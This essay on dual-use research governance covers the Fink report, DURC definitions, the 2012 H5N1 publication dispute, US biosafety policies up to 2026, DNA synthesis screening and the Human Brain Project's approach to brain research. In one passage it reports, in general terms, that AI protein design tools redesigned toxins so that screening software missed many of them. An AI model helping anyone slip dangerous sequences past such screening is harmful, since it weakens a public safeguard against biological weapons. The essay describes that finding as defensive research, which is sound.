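In the autumn of 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. In 2002 a laboratory in New York State announced it had made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. The US National Research Council, which had examined encryption policy a few years before, asked a committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink to look at biology. The committee's report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), is usually called the Fink report.

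*Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* named seven kinds of "experiments of concern" that experts should review before the work begins. These experiments would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change the species it can infect, help it escape detection, or turn an agent or toxin into a usable weapon. All seven are defined by their result, whatever the microbe. The mousepox study would have qualified, although no list of weapons agents included mousepox.

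The Fink committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, through universities' existing biosafety committees. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2007 the board proposed defining dual use research of concern (DURC) as research that, on current understanding, can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. The Human Brain Project's ethics group later adapted this definition to brain research.

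### How broad the definition should be

The board's wording has several qualifications, and philosophers were arguing at the time about whether such qualifications were necessary. Seumas Miller and Michael Selgelid published the longest treatment, *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-Use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, in 2007. They say a dual-use dilemma arises when the same research can serve good purposes and bad ones. The researcher typically intends only good, but other people may misuse her work, so she has to choose between continuing, which may help a murderer, and stopping, which may deprive patients of a treatment.

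An obvious objection is that almost any knowledge qualifies as dual use. The germ theory of disease has helped poisoners as well as people trying to prevent infection. A study of how influenza moves through railway stations could help a health ministry or an attacker. If nearly every paper in a biology library is dual use, reviewers cannot use the label to decide which ones to read. David Resnik made a version of this objection in a short reply to Miller and Selgelid in 2009.

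A broad definition is defensible in ethics if the label only identifies research that needs a moral judgement, and most of that research will pass. It does little harm as long as the next step is selective. Miller and Selgelid take such a step by building on the Fink report to sort types of experiment by how much danger they pose. This defence helps less with regulation, because somebody has to assess each project, and a university may have thousands of them.

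A second answer relies on the word "directly" in the board's definition. Most people would agree that germ theory is very far from any particular attack, and that a detailed account of how to make a particular microbe more contagious is close to one. However, the distance between a result and its misuse depends on who is reading. It also shrinks as equipment improves and other scientists publish the missing pieces, so a result that a reviewer correctly calls harmless may no longer be harmless five years later.

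John Forge's *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"* (2010) instead argues that the mere possibility of a bad use is too weak a test, whether the item is research, a technology or a finished object. There must also be people with the means and the will to misuse it. On his provisional definition, an item is dual use if weapons were not its original main purpose and there is either a high enough risk that someone will use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone will use it as an improvised weapon. Passenger aircraft show why the definition needs to include improvised weapons. Nobody uses an airliner to design a weapon, but the hijackers of September 2001 used airliners as weapons.

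Forge's definition excludes most of the library, but it also makes whether research counts as dual use depend on facts that biologists rarely have. Whether the mousepox result was dual use in 2001 would depend on who had smallpox virus, who had the skill to alter it, and who wanted to. Two laboratories, one American and one Russian, officially hold the virus. An intelligence service might know something about unofficial stocks, but the scientist who fills in the review form does not. The definition therefore seems more useful to a government deciding which technologies to guard than to a university deciding which experiments to approve.

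### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin sent papers to *Science* and *Nature*. Working separately, each group had made a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use to study human influenza. Natural H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but hardly ever passed from one person to another, and the groups wanted to learn whether it could become a pandemic virus.

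In December 2011 the advisory board recommended, without dissent, that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. It was the first time the board had asked for such cuts. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that the pause lasted a year and ended the month before the US government released two new policy documents.

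The board met again at the end of March 2012 and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and by 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

Several things had changed in between. The revised papers were clearer and showed that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. Health officials had argued that they needed the details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. The board had also learned how hard a partial release would be. American export rules exempt published research, so sending the withheld parts to a foreign health ministry might have required a licence, and nobody had a system for deciding which scientists could see them.

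The split vote shows that eighteen well-informed people could read the same paper, apply the same definition and disagree, though the reversal does not prove that the board was arbitrary. The board voted after the experiments were over, when it could only advise on publication. The Fink committee had wanted review before the work began for just this reason.

The Dutch government treated Fouchier's manuscript as an export and told him to get a licence before sending it to *Science*. He did so under protest. In 2013 a court in Haarlem upheld the requirement, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and so fell outside the exemption for basic scientific research. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether the exemption applied. The exemptions for open science therefore protect a paper less securely than scientists tend to assume, at least in Europe.

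### Fifteen agents, and what they missed

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting, the US government issued its first DURC policy. It applied to research that federal agencies conducted or paid for. A reviewer first checked whether the project involved one of 15 agents and toxins, among them anthrax, plague, Ebola, smallpox and highly pathogenic bird flu. If it did, the reviewer asked whether the work would produce one of seven effects, similar to those in the Fink report. The reviewer had to judge whether the work met the definition of DURC and needed a plan to reduce the risk only if both answers were yes. A second policy in 2014 made universities responsible for the first checks.

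The list made the first step quick and predictable. A scientist could see in a minute whether her microbe was on it, and two universities would give the same answer. But mousepox was not on it, so the experiment that had started the discussion would have gone unreviewed. Horsepox was not on it either. A Canadian team rebuilt that virus, an apparently extinct relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA and described the work in a 2018 paper. Critics said the paper made smallpox itself easier to produce. The team worked outside the United States with money from a private company, so the American policy would not have covered it even if the virus had been on the list.

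Tying the rules to federal funding also left a gap inside the country. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security. Federal policy mostly does not cover privately funded work unless it involves agents listed by the Federal Select Agent Program, a separate register of dangerous microbes and toxins. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that when a coronavirus study at Boston University caused alarm in 2022, university officials said the rules did not apply because the federal government had not paid for it.

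A separate federal policy from 2017 covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It defined them as likely to be both highly contagious and highly lethal, rather than listing them. That definition also proved to be poor. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) pointed out in the New York Times that Covid devastated the world despite its low fatality rate because it is so contagious. The advisory board's report, NSABB (2023), likewise found the definitions too narrow because they put too much weight on pathogens with both properties.

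Replacing the list with judgement lets committees reach different decisions about the same experiment, mostly because of the words "reasonably anticipated". The government later explained that an outcome meets this test if scientists in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", even if they are far from sure. Nobody put a number on "non-trivial". Suppose one university's committee takes it to mean a chance of at least 1 in 100 and another's takes it to mean 1 in 10. Only the first university would have to review an experiment with a 5% chance of making a virus more contagious, though both committees would have followed the rule. In practice they would also disagree about whether the chance was 5%, since the experiment is worth doing only because nobody knows how it will turn out.

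### From oversight to prohibition

The May 2024 policy tried to fix the gaps by making the list much longer and adding a category for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for stricter rules since the bird flu dispute, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would learn so little about the projects under review.

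The policy never fully took effect. Universities had until 6 May 2025 to comply, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told officials to replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime, they were to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that gives an organism new or stronger properties. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted at the time that several experts thought the order so vague that it might stop useful, low-risk studies. The 120 days ran out in September, and Reason (2025) reported that month that no new policy had appeared.

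The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, came ten months late. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bans federal money for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The seven outcomes are nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, but the list of fifteen agents is gone.

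| | 2012 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | 15 named agents and toxins | A much longer set, plus pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Any biological agent that can cause harm |
| Experiments covered | Seven outcomes | Nine outcomes, plus enhancing a possible pandemic pathogen | Seven outcomes, close to those of 2012 |
| Consequence | Review and a plan to reduce risk | The same, with higher-level review for pandemic pathogens | No federal money; an independent board reviews doubtful cases |

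This approach can cover organisms that don't exist yet and so couldn't be on a list of known pathogens. For example, the policy bans the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Some scientists fear these microbes could harm all natural life.

The term "biological agent" now excludes almost nothing. It covers any microorganism that can cause disease in any living thing, or spoil food, water or equipment, so bread mould seems to qualify. Whether the policy covers a piece of research therefore depends almost entirely on the phrase about societal consequences, which the policy defines largely through examples such as a surge in hospital admissions. A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that leads to medical countermeasures, so what the policy presents as a flat ban includes a balancing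 test.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR), calls the policy "a single, clear standard" that replaces complex and subjective ones. But Lipsitch says officials could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His view is more persuasive, particularly because he has wanted tighter rules for more than a decade.

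The suspension's effects so far support him. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that 40 projects have been on hold since 2025 and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis was never among the fifteen agents, but its researchers routinely study drug resistance, and creating resistance is one of the seven outcomes. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) said that the country should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

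The scientist still makes the first judgement and must state in writing whether a proposal could produce a banned outcome. Her university certifies the answer, and the new independent board may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A researcher or university that violates the policy can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. These penalties make the policy far easier to enforce than its predecessors. Because the definition is vague, they also give cautious scientists good reason to avoid the whole area. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, says the policy is meant to have this effect.

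Guidance that might settle some of this was due on 17 November 2026, although the policy's introduction allows two more months. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main federal funder of medical research, keeps the flagged projects paused until the guidance is published and the independent board exists.

Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a new virus on a computer but not to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy only sets up a group to watch developments in AI and biology. AI companies run their own tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The policy treats turning a design into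 a physical thing as the dangerous step, and for most laboratories that step involves ordering DNA.

### Screening orders for DNA

A biologist who wants a gene usually enters its sequence on a supplier's website and receives the DNA by post. The supplier can check the order before making anything. This is an unusually good point for a control because the harm has not happened, the supplier knows what the customer wants, and refusing is easy. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace this screening to the synthetic poliovirus of 2002. Companies developed screening software for voluntary use in the mid-2000s, and ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* dates the first federal guidance to 2010.

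In the standard method, software compares each order with databases of known sequences and flags it if the closest match belongs to a regulated pathogen or toxin. A staff member then reviews the flagged order and may ask the customer what it is for. The rules that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security set out for suppliers under the 2024 federal framework used this "best match" test. The test is a very pure form of list-based control, with the list of regulated agents translated into genetic sequences. The questions to the customer add a small end-use control, which is necessary because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a flagged sequence.

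Resemblance is only a rough guide to danger. Dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so some flags are false alarms. Missing a dangerous sequence is a more serious error. A protein toxin is poisonous because of what it does in the body, and proteins with quite different sequences can do the same thing. Screening would therefore miss a harmful protein that resembles nothing on the list.

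This worry was mostly theoretical while few people could design such a protein, but AI design tools changed that. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that these tools could redesign harmful proteins so that widely used screening software missed many of them. Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have worked. Before publishing, the team told the software's makers, who released patches that caught most of the redesigned sequences.

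Horvitz also reported a further test the following year, in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two of four repaired programs reliably recognised even short stretches of redesigned sequences, and upgrades improved the other two. The paper takes this as confirmation that the repairs work, but still calls developing other kinds of screening urgent. The urgency is reasonable because each repair responds to existing design tools, and the next tools will be better.

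The *Science* paper also dealt with the publication problem that the bird flu board could not solve in 2012, when nobody was able to offer controlled access to sensitive data. The paper omits its most sensitive data. A biosecurity organisation holds them and checks who is asking and why before releasing anything.

The main alternative is to screen sequences by their function instead of by what they look like. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers were to take a step in this direction from October 2026 by looking for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whichever organism it came from. But ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* carries a notice that the May 2025 order sent the framework back for revision or replacement.

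Function is also harder to determine than resemblance. In 2010 a National Research Council committee judged that nobody would be able to predict a pathogen's dangerous properties from its sequence alone in the foreseeable future. AI has since made proteins' properties much easier to predict, but a protein's effect still depends on the organism and the dose. Many harmless proteins have functions that matter in disease, such as sticking to human cells, so a broad functional test could overwhelm suppliers with false alarms. A good database of harmful functions would also help attackers.

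Google DeepMind has tried to avoid the problem with a hidden watermark that its design tools would leave in the proteins they generate. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that does not impair how the proteins work. A supplier that found the watermark would know the sequence came from AI, which is useful for tracing it, but not whether the protein was dangerous. An attacker could also choose a design tool that leaves no watermark.

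The White House issued a replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and must check who their customers are. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers had largely vouched for themselves until now. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

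NIST will keep the official list of sequences of concern, so resemblance will still matter. But it will also test screening programs by trying to get dangerous sequences past them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) had recommended building on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what a screening program can do. Testing performance seems a sensible way to avoid the argument between resemblance and function. The government can require a program to catch redesigned toxins, let its maker work out how, and make the test harder as design tools improve.

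The policy also covers benchtop machines, which would otherwise let a laboratory print DNA without involving a supplier. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a machine must not run a job unless verified software has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The policy cannot bind anyone who takes no federal money. The DNA companies themselves have asked for a law that would. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists their leaders among the signatories of an open letter in June, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Responsible suppliers pay for screening and lose customers to competitors that skip it, so a rule for everyone would also help them commercially. Bills are before both houses of Congress. Until one passes,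 a private buyer in the United States can order from a supplier that does not screen.

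## The Human Brain Project: a civilian-only rule for brain research

The American government controls risky biology mainly through conditions on its research money. The European Union used a simpler condition. For about forty years, its main research programmes funded only work with civilian aims. The Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, was one of the largest projects they ever supported. It received about €400 million from the EU and involved more than 500 scientists and engineers at over 100 universities, hospitals and research institutes in some 20 countries.

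The project combined neuroscience with computing. Its teams built models of the brain, collected medical data and developed a shared digital platform, EBRAINS, where other researchers could find data and run simulations. Some groups worked on neuromorphic computers, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, and others on neurorobotics, which connects models of the brain to robot bodies. The European Commission hoped it would lead to personalised treatments for brain diseases and European leadership in computing. Armies also want better computers and robots, so the project was a hard test for a civilian-only rule.

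### What the rule allowed

Horizon 2020 funded most of the project's work. Article 19 of the law behind the programme required research to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Applicants filled in an ethics checklist and assessed their own plans. Ulnicane explains that their answers became part of the grant agreement, and that the Commission could check them through reviews and audits.

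The rule was less strict than it sounds. The Commission stated in its guidance that an exclusive civil focus "does not rule out the participation of military partners". Researchers could also develop generic technologies that met both civil and military needs, as long as the research clearly aimed at civil applications. A defence ministry's laboratory could therefore help to develop image analysis for hospitals and later use the same method to find tanks, provided that finding tanks was not one of the project's aims.

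A much stricter rule would have been hard to apply. According to a history of the EU programmes that Ulnicane cites, the Commission had recognised by the mid-1990s that half of the projects had a strong dual-use aspect, especially in aeronautics, information technology and materials. Excluding these projects would have removed much of the technology research that the programmes existed to support.

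Officials could apply the rule before work began, and they could enforce it because applicants had put their aims in writing. But officials can learn little from a statement of aims about what other people will do with the results. Mahfoud, Aicardi, Datta and Rose, social scientists who worked on the project, argued in Issues in Science and Technology that regulating intentions can hardly prevent later hostile use of research that began with good ones.

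The checklist had a separate question about whether anyone could misuse the results for unethical purposes. But the Commission took its definition of dual use from export law, which concerns goods, software and technology. A scientist who studies how nerve cells signal to each other may have no such product, so she can honestly answer that dual use does not apply to her work. Ulnicane objects that the definition discouraged reflection among these scientists, whose work was still early enough to change.

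### Where the research strained the rule

Neuromorphic computing had the most obvious military uses. Mahfoud and colleagues expected large brain-mapping projects to improve computer design and algorithms so that machines could recognise faces in moving video as well as in still pictures. This would help police surveillance and might help autonomous weapons choose targets. Face recognition in video has since become routine, as they predicted, but mostly through machine learning on conventional chips rather than through brain research. This suggests that a funder could have achieved little by restricting the brain research.

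Neurorobotics raised a similar problem. Software that steers a robot around hospital furniture may also be useful on a battlefield, and the project's ethics team listed weaponised robots among its concerns.

Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine, already had civilian and military uses. They let paralysed people move a cursor, and games companies were developing them for hands-free play. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had used them to speed up image searches by detecting the brain's response when an analyst spots a target. DARPA also funded part of the American BRAIN Initiative, with openly military aims. European scientists publishing in this field could expect military laboratories to read their papers.

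A civilian-only rule has little effect after publication. The Human Brain Project was building a research platform for wide use, and some of its researchers worried about who would use it and for what. Restricting access was possible but would have defeated much of the platform's purpose.

Partners with military funding were another difficulty. The EU now has a European Defence Fund separate from its civilian research funding, and Ulnicane asks how a laboratory with money from both can keep its civilian and defence research apart. The laboratory can keep separate budgets, but the same scientist may use what she learns on one grant in her work on the other.

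Partner countries had military interests too. Israel took part in the project, though it has not ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention or joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Mahfoud and colleagues thought it plausible that Israel was still developing chemical agents that act on the nervous system. They cited unusually severe injuries from pepper pellets used against protesters in 2005, which is thin evidence. Even if Israel was developing such agents, an Israeli partner would not have broken the civilian rule, which applied only to the funded research.

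### Four domains instead of two

Mahfoud and colleagues proposed that regulators identify harmful political, security, intelligence and military (PSIM) uses instead of relying on the division between civil and military research.

Their political domain covers authorities' use of neuroscience to manage what people think or do. In a 2015 experiment, Roberta Sellaro and colleagues passed a weak electric current through the front of volunteers' heads while they sorted names and good or bad qualities into groups. The current reduced their measured bias against outsiders. A government that could weaken a prejudice might also learn to strengthen one. The danger was remote, though, because someone has to attach electrodes to each person, and nobody was sure which parts of the brain the current affected.

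The security example is calmatives, drugs that act on the central nervous system to incapacitate people. Russian forces used one to end a theatre siege in Moscow in 2002, and it killed many of the hostages. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so some governments might have considered calmatives legal. The treaty's members largely closed this gap in December 2021, when they voted that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. Their decision restricts this use of the drugs but does not restrict research on anaesthetics.

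The intelligence example is a helmet that shines infrared light through the skull to measure oxygen in the blood, a rough sign of brain activity. It was first used in medicine. By 2006, American researchers with military and homeland security funding were recommending it for lie detection, partly because the wearer can move around. But most lie-detection studies ask volunteers to lie, and a frightened suspect's brain may behave quite differently, whether or not she is guilty.

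To help wounded soldiers, DARPA invested heavily in implants that let people move an artificial limb by thought. In theory, a soldier could also use an implant to control distant robots.

Only the last of these four examples requires an army. Police forces and interior ministries are civilian bodies in most countries, so a research project that helped either of them manipulate or interrogate people could have complied with the EU's rule. The PSIM proposal is most convincing here because it identifies harms that the civilian-military division leaves out.

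### How the project wrote its own definition

The Human Brain Project was unusually well equipped to work on such questions. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023), who all worked on the project, report in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* that it spent between 4% and 5% of its budget on research into ethics and society. On €400 million, that would be €16 million to €20 million over ten years.

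The ethics team began drafting an Opinion on "Responsible Dual Use" in 2015 and published it in December 2018. The team followed an approach called responsible research and innovation, in which scientists, outside experts and the public discuss the likely consequences of research while the work is under way. It held webinars and workshops with dual-use specialists and policymakers, and checked existing rules for ambiguities.

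The project also sought the public's views. The Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use* reports that 2,289 people in 12 countries took part. In late 2017, 2,048 of them answered an online survey after reading or watching explanations of the research, and the other 241 attended full-day workshops. The organisers advertised the survey, so it probably attracted people already interested in the subject, and its results may not represent Europeans in general.

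Most participants supported brain research but worried about its political, security, intelligence and military (PSIM) uses. Their most common concerns were surveillance, privacy and hacking, artificial intelligence, and social or political manipulation. Few of these are specifically military, which supports the team's view that a civilian-only rule missed much of what people feared. Participants also asked for international regulation and a permanent body to monitor and enforce it.

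Under the Opinion, neuroscience and brain-inspired computing for use in the four domains are "of concern" if they have potential uses that threaten citizens' peace, health, safety, security or well-being, or if researchers carry out the work "without responsible regard to such potential uses". This definition is much broader than the American definition of dual use research of concern, which covers only direct misuse.

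The Opinion recommended that the project assess its research for such uses, ensure that others used its data and services responsibly, teach its scientists about misuse, and consider the conditions for working with institutions that take military money. It also recommended that the EU look beyond researchers' intentions and create an advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with PSIM potential. Its other recommendations were better education for neuroscientists everywhere and self-regulation by industry and research institutions.

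The project's directors set up a Dual Use Working Group in December 2018 to put the advice into practice. Most of its members were "ethics rapporteurs", researchers or managers each part of the project had appointed to report on ethical issues. About 15 people usually met online for an hour every two months. Each rapporteur also wrote a short annual internal report and discussed it with the ethics team and an independent advisory board. These reports now had to cover possible misuse.

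Ulnicane and colleagues call this a "light" approach and explain that the rapporteurs had other jobs and many other ethical issues to handle. Six hours of meetings a year is very little for a project with more than 500 researchers, even with the reports and follow-up discussions. The citizens had asked for a body that could enforce rules, but this group worked by persuasion.

### Does PSIM sort research?

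Suppose a team studies how the brain follows a moving object and writes an algorithm that tracks people in video. A hospital could use it to notice when a patient falls. A government could use it to identify protesters, a border force to watch a fence, a spy agency to follow a diplomat, and an army to aim a weapon. Because the algorithm has uses in all four PSIM domains, a reviewer can use the categories to ask four good questions about the project, but can't decide from them whether to fund it.

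Knowing that research has a political or military use does not show whether that use is harmful either. Mahfoud and colleagues accept that governments have always tried to influence people, for example through campaigns against smoking, and that basing such campaigns on neuroscience may raise few ethical concerns. Somebody still has to decide which uses are harmful, and people will disagree about that more than about whether a buyer is an army.

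Because of the Opinion's words about "responsible regard", the same experiment could be of concern in a laboratory that had never discussed misuse but not in one that had. This makes sense if the aim is to change how scientists behave, but it is a poor way to find dangerous knowledge, because an attacker can use a result just as well whether or not the scientists considered misuse.

Researchers often told the working group either that misuse of such early research was a very remote possibility or that anything can be misused. Neither answer helps anyone choose between projects. Some rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, who could misread the question as being about military research and report no dual-use issues.

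The team had more success with small workshops in 2017 and 2018. It chose laboratories whose work seemed likely to raise concerns and invited about 20 people to each workshop. Most were doctoral students and young researchers, who did most of the experiments. What they said was confidential. At the scientists' suggestion, they discussed science-fiction scenarios that resembled their work without describing it directly. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues mention one topic, the security of open supercomputing platforms, in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, and say that many of the scientists were already aware of these problems.

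According to Ulnicane and colleagues, the workshops changed how the teams involved reported on the implications of their work, and produced recommendations for yearly discussions in each laboratory. But the workshops took so long to prepare that the organizers could not hold them for all of the project's hundred or more laboratories.

The main argument for discussion over compliance is that nobody can list the misuses of a technology that does not exist yet, so a checklist will contain only the dangers its writers already know. Scientists also learn to treat ethics as paperwork, and many on the project thought first of approvals and reporting duties when the ethics team raised the subject. The team therefore refused requests for a dual-use checklist and told managers that identifying misuse required continuing discussion as the research developed.

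This is a good argument against relying on a checklist alone, but a weaker one against having a checklist at all, since a short list of known dangers would not have stopped anyone from discussing unknown ones. A checklist also gives consistent answers, as the American list of fifteen agents does, and an auditor can see whether a laboratory completed it. Outsiders can't easily judge a confidential discussion, and Ulnicane and colleagues concede that success in changing a research culture is hard to measure.

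They describe better reporting and greater awareness, but no experiment that the working group stopped or redirected. Aicardi and colleagues, who are franker about this limit, conclude that such exercises need some mechanism to give them "traction on the priorities and direction of research", and that the people who run them need an accepted role with a project's governing bodies. The resources left for other scientists are mostly educational. The Human Brain Project's *Dual Use of Concern and Misuse*, an online training tool, presents a fictional character facing a dilemma, followed by a quiz.

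The 2018 proposal also drew two published replies in Issues in Science and Technology. In one, an arms control scholar at the University of Bradford welcomed more precision about political, security and intelligence uses but wanted to keep "dual use" for military ones, especially chemical and biological weapons, arguing that specialists have used the term for so long that a new one would only confuse them.

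The other reply came from an ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, who quoted the philosopher Neil Levy's view that manipulation is manipulation whether or not it involves neuroscience. Facebook, for example, was struggling at the time to decide whether to remove Infowars, a site that spread conspiracy theories by ordinary means. On this view, political misuse calls for stronger institutions to deal with propaganda, and abusive interrogation calls for a firm law against torture. The ethicist also urged armies to be more open about their brain research, since secrecy causes much of the fear.

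This seems right for most of the PSIM examples. A ban on torture protects a prisoner from brain scanners as well as older methods, whichever laboratory developed the scanner. PSIM categories may therefore be more useful to legislators, who can prohibit a use, than to research funders, who have to decide years before anyone knows what the uses will be. The decision on calmatives is an example of prohibiting a use.

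### The EU abandons the civilian rule

By the time the Human Brain Project ended, the war in Ukraine was also weakening support for the rule. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 had made European governments want more defence research, and the fighting had shown how quickly an army could adapt civilian drones. In January 2024 the Commission set out three options for the research programme that will start in 2028: keep the civilian rule, allow dual-use projects in parts of the programme, or create another fund for defence research.

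Science|Business, a research policy news service, reported that most universities and research organisations wanted to keep the civilian-only rule, while businesses were more open to changing it. Almost nobody wanted another fund. The Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes, warned that military research could exclude foreign scientists from projects and damage public trust in science. Science Europe, which represents research funders, took no side but insisted on protecting the money for basic research. The Norwegian University of Science and Technology cautiously favoured changing the rule, because fields such as AI, biotechnology and sensors matter to both civil and military systems.

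The Commission went ahead in July 2025, when it proposed Horizon Europe 2028–2034. Presenting the proposal, research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva said the programme would be "open to dual use by default", as Science|Business reported. Until then, the Commission had suggested exempting only the European Innovation Council, the part of the programme that backs start-ups and other risky ventures, from the civilian-only rule. The proposal would also nearly double the programme's budget, to €175 billion over seven years.

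Zaharieva argued that the division between civil and defence applications is "very often artificial". The Human Brain Project's ethics team had started from almost the same premise but concluded that funders should look for more kinds of harmful use. The Commission concluded that funders should pay for military uses as well. The premise is compatible with both conclusions, because a funder that cannot separate civil from military research still has to choose what to support. That choice depends on whether it is more afraid of a Russian attack or of misuse by its own authorities.

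Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the plan. At a conference that September, Eszter Lakos, a conservative who sits on both the research and defence committees, called dual use a necessity. René Repasi, a social democrat, feared confidentiality requirements, limits on foreign researchers and more bureaucracy. Science|Business reported that Christian Ehler, from Lakos's political group, had similar worries. Agence Europe's *European ministers in favour of implementing dual-use projects in Horizon Europe programme* reports that national research ministers supported the change on 30 September, with conditions.

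The EU amended the current programme before 2028 through a package of laws known as the Defence Mini-Omnibus. According to EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call* (2026), since June 2026 small companies with dual-use technologies such as AI, quantum computing or robotics can apply to the European Innovation Council for grants of up to €2.5 million and investments of up to €30 million. A separate €100 million call is for defence companies, including makers of drones and missile defences. No EU funding programme had bought shares in defence companies before.

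The member states agreed their position on most of the new programme on 26 June 2026, after nine compromise texts (Council of the EU, 2026). They made "dual-use by design" a principle of the whole programme. Special calls would fund dual-use technologies, but other parts of the programme could fund them too. The European Innovation Council could also fund projects with purely military aims, up to a budget limit.

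EUA (2026), an analysis by the European University Association, objects to the last two points. It would confine dual-use research to clearly identified calls with strong safeguards. This would at least be easy to apply, since scientists would know from the call which rules they had accepted. It would not show which research has military uses, because work funded under a civilian call could still lead to a better drone. But it would limit the number of laboratories dealing with secrecy and restrictions on foreign colleagues.

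Other university groups have focused on what the new term means. CESAER, an association of science and technology universities, complains that officials apply "dual-use" too loosely and inconsistently across the planned EU programmes (CESAER, 2026). The League of European Research Universities (LERU) has asked the Commission to explain what it means by "research with dual-use potential" and how this relates to export law, according to ERA Portal Austria's *LERU requests safeguards for dual-use research in FP10* (2026). This matters because a scientist with a dual-use grant will need to know whether she can send her results to a colleague in Brazil without a licence.

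The Guild, another association of universities, would treat dual-use research as an exception and sort it partly by how close it is to a product. Funders use a scale of nine "technology readiness levels" to describe a technology's progress from an idea to a working system. The Guild proposes minimal restrictions at the three lowest levels, with dual-use funding calls mainly at higher ones, according to a summary of its paper in ERA Portal Austria's *The Guild urges safeguards as FP10 opens to dual-use research* (2026).

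Much of the Human Brain Project's research would probably have counted as early-stage. The Guild's approach waits until the uses of such work are clearer, and by then scientists will often have published the results.

The Parliament's research committee adopted its position on 10 November 2026 by 67 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. A separate vote to open negotiations with the member states passed by 65 to 18, with two abstentions. The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026) reports that the committee wants to increase the budget to €200 billion and create a council of at least 30 independent experts to advise on research priorities. The article does not mention dual use.

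That month, a study for the Parliament's technology panel recommended giving dual-use technologies priority in the EU's 2028–2034 budget, according to European Science-Media Hub's *Europe's dual-use challenge* (2026). The study's main concern was commercial. Europe has one of the highest concentrations of quantum researchers but holds only about 10% of quantum patents, compared with about 49% for the United States.

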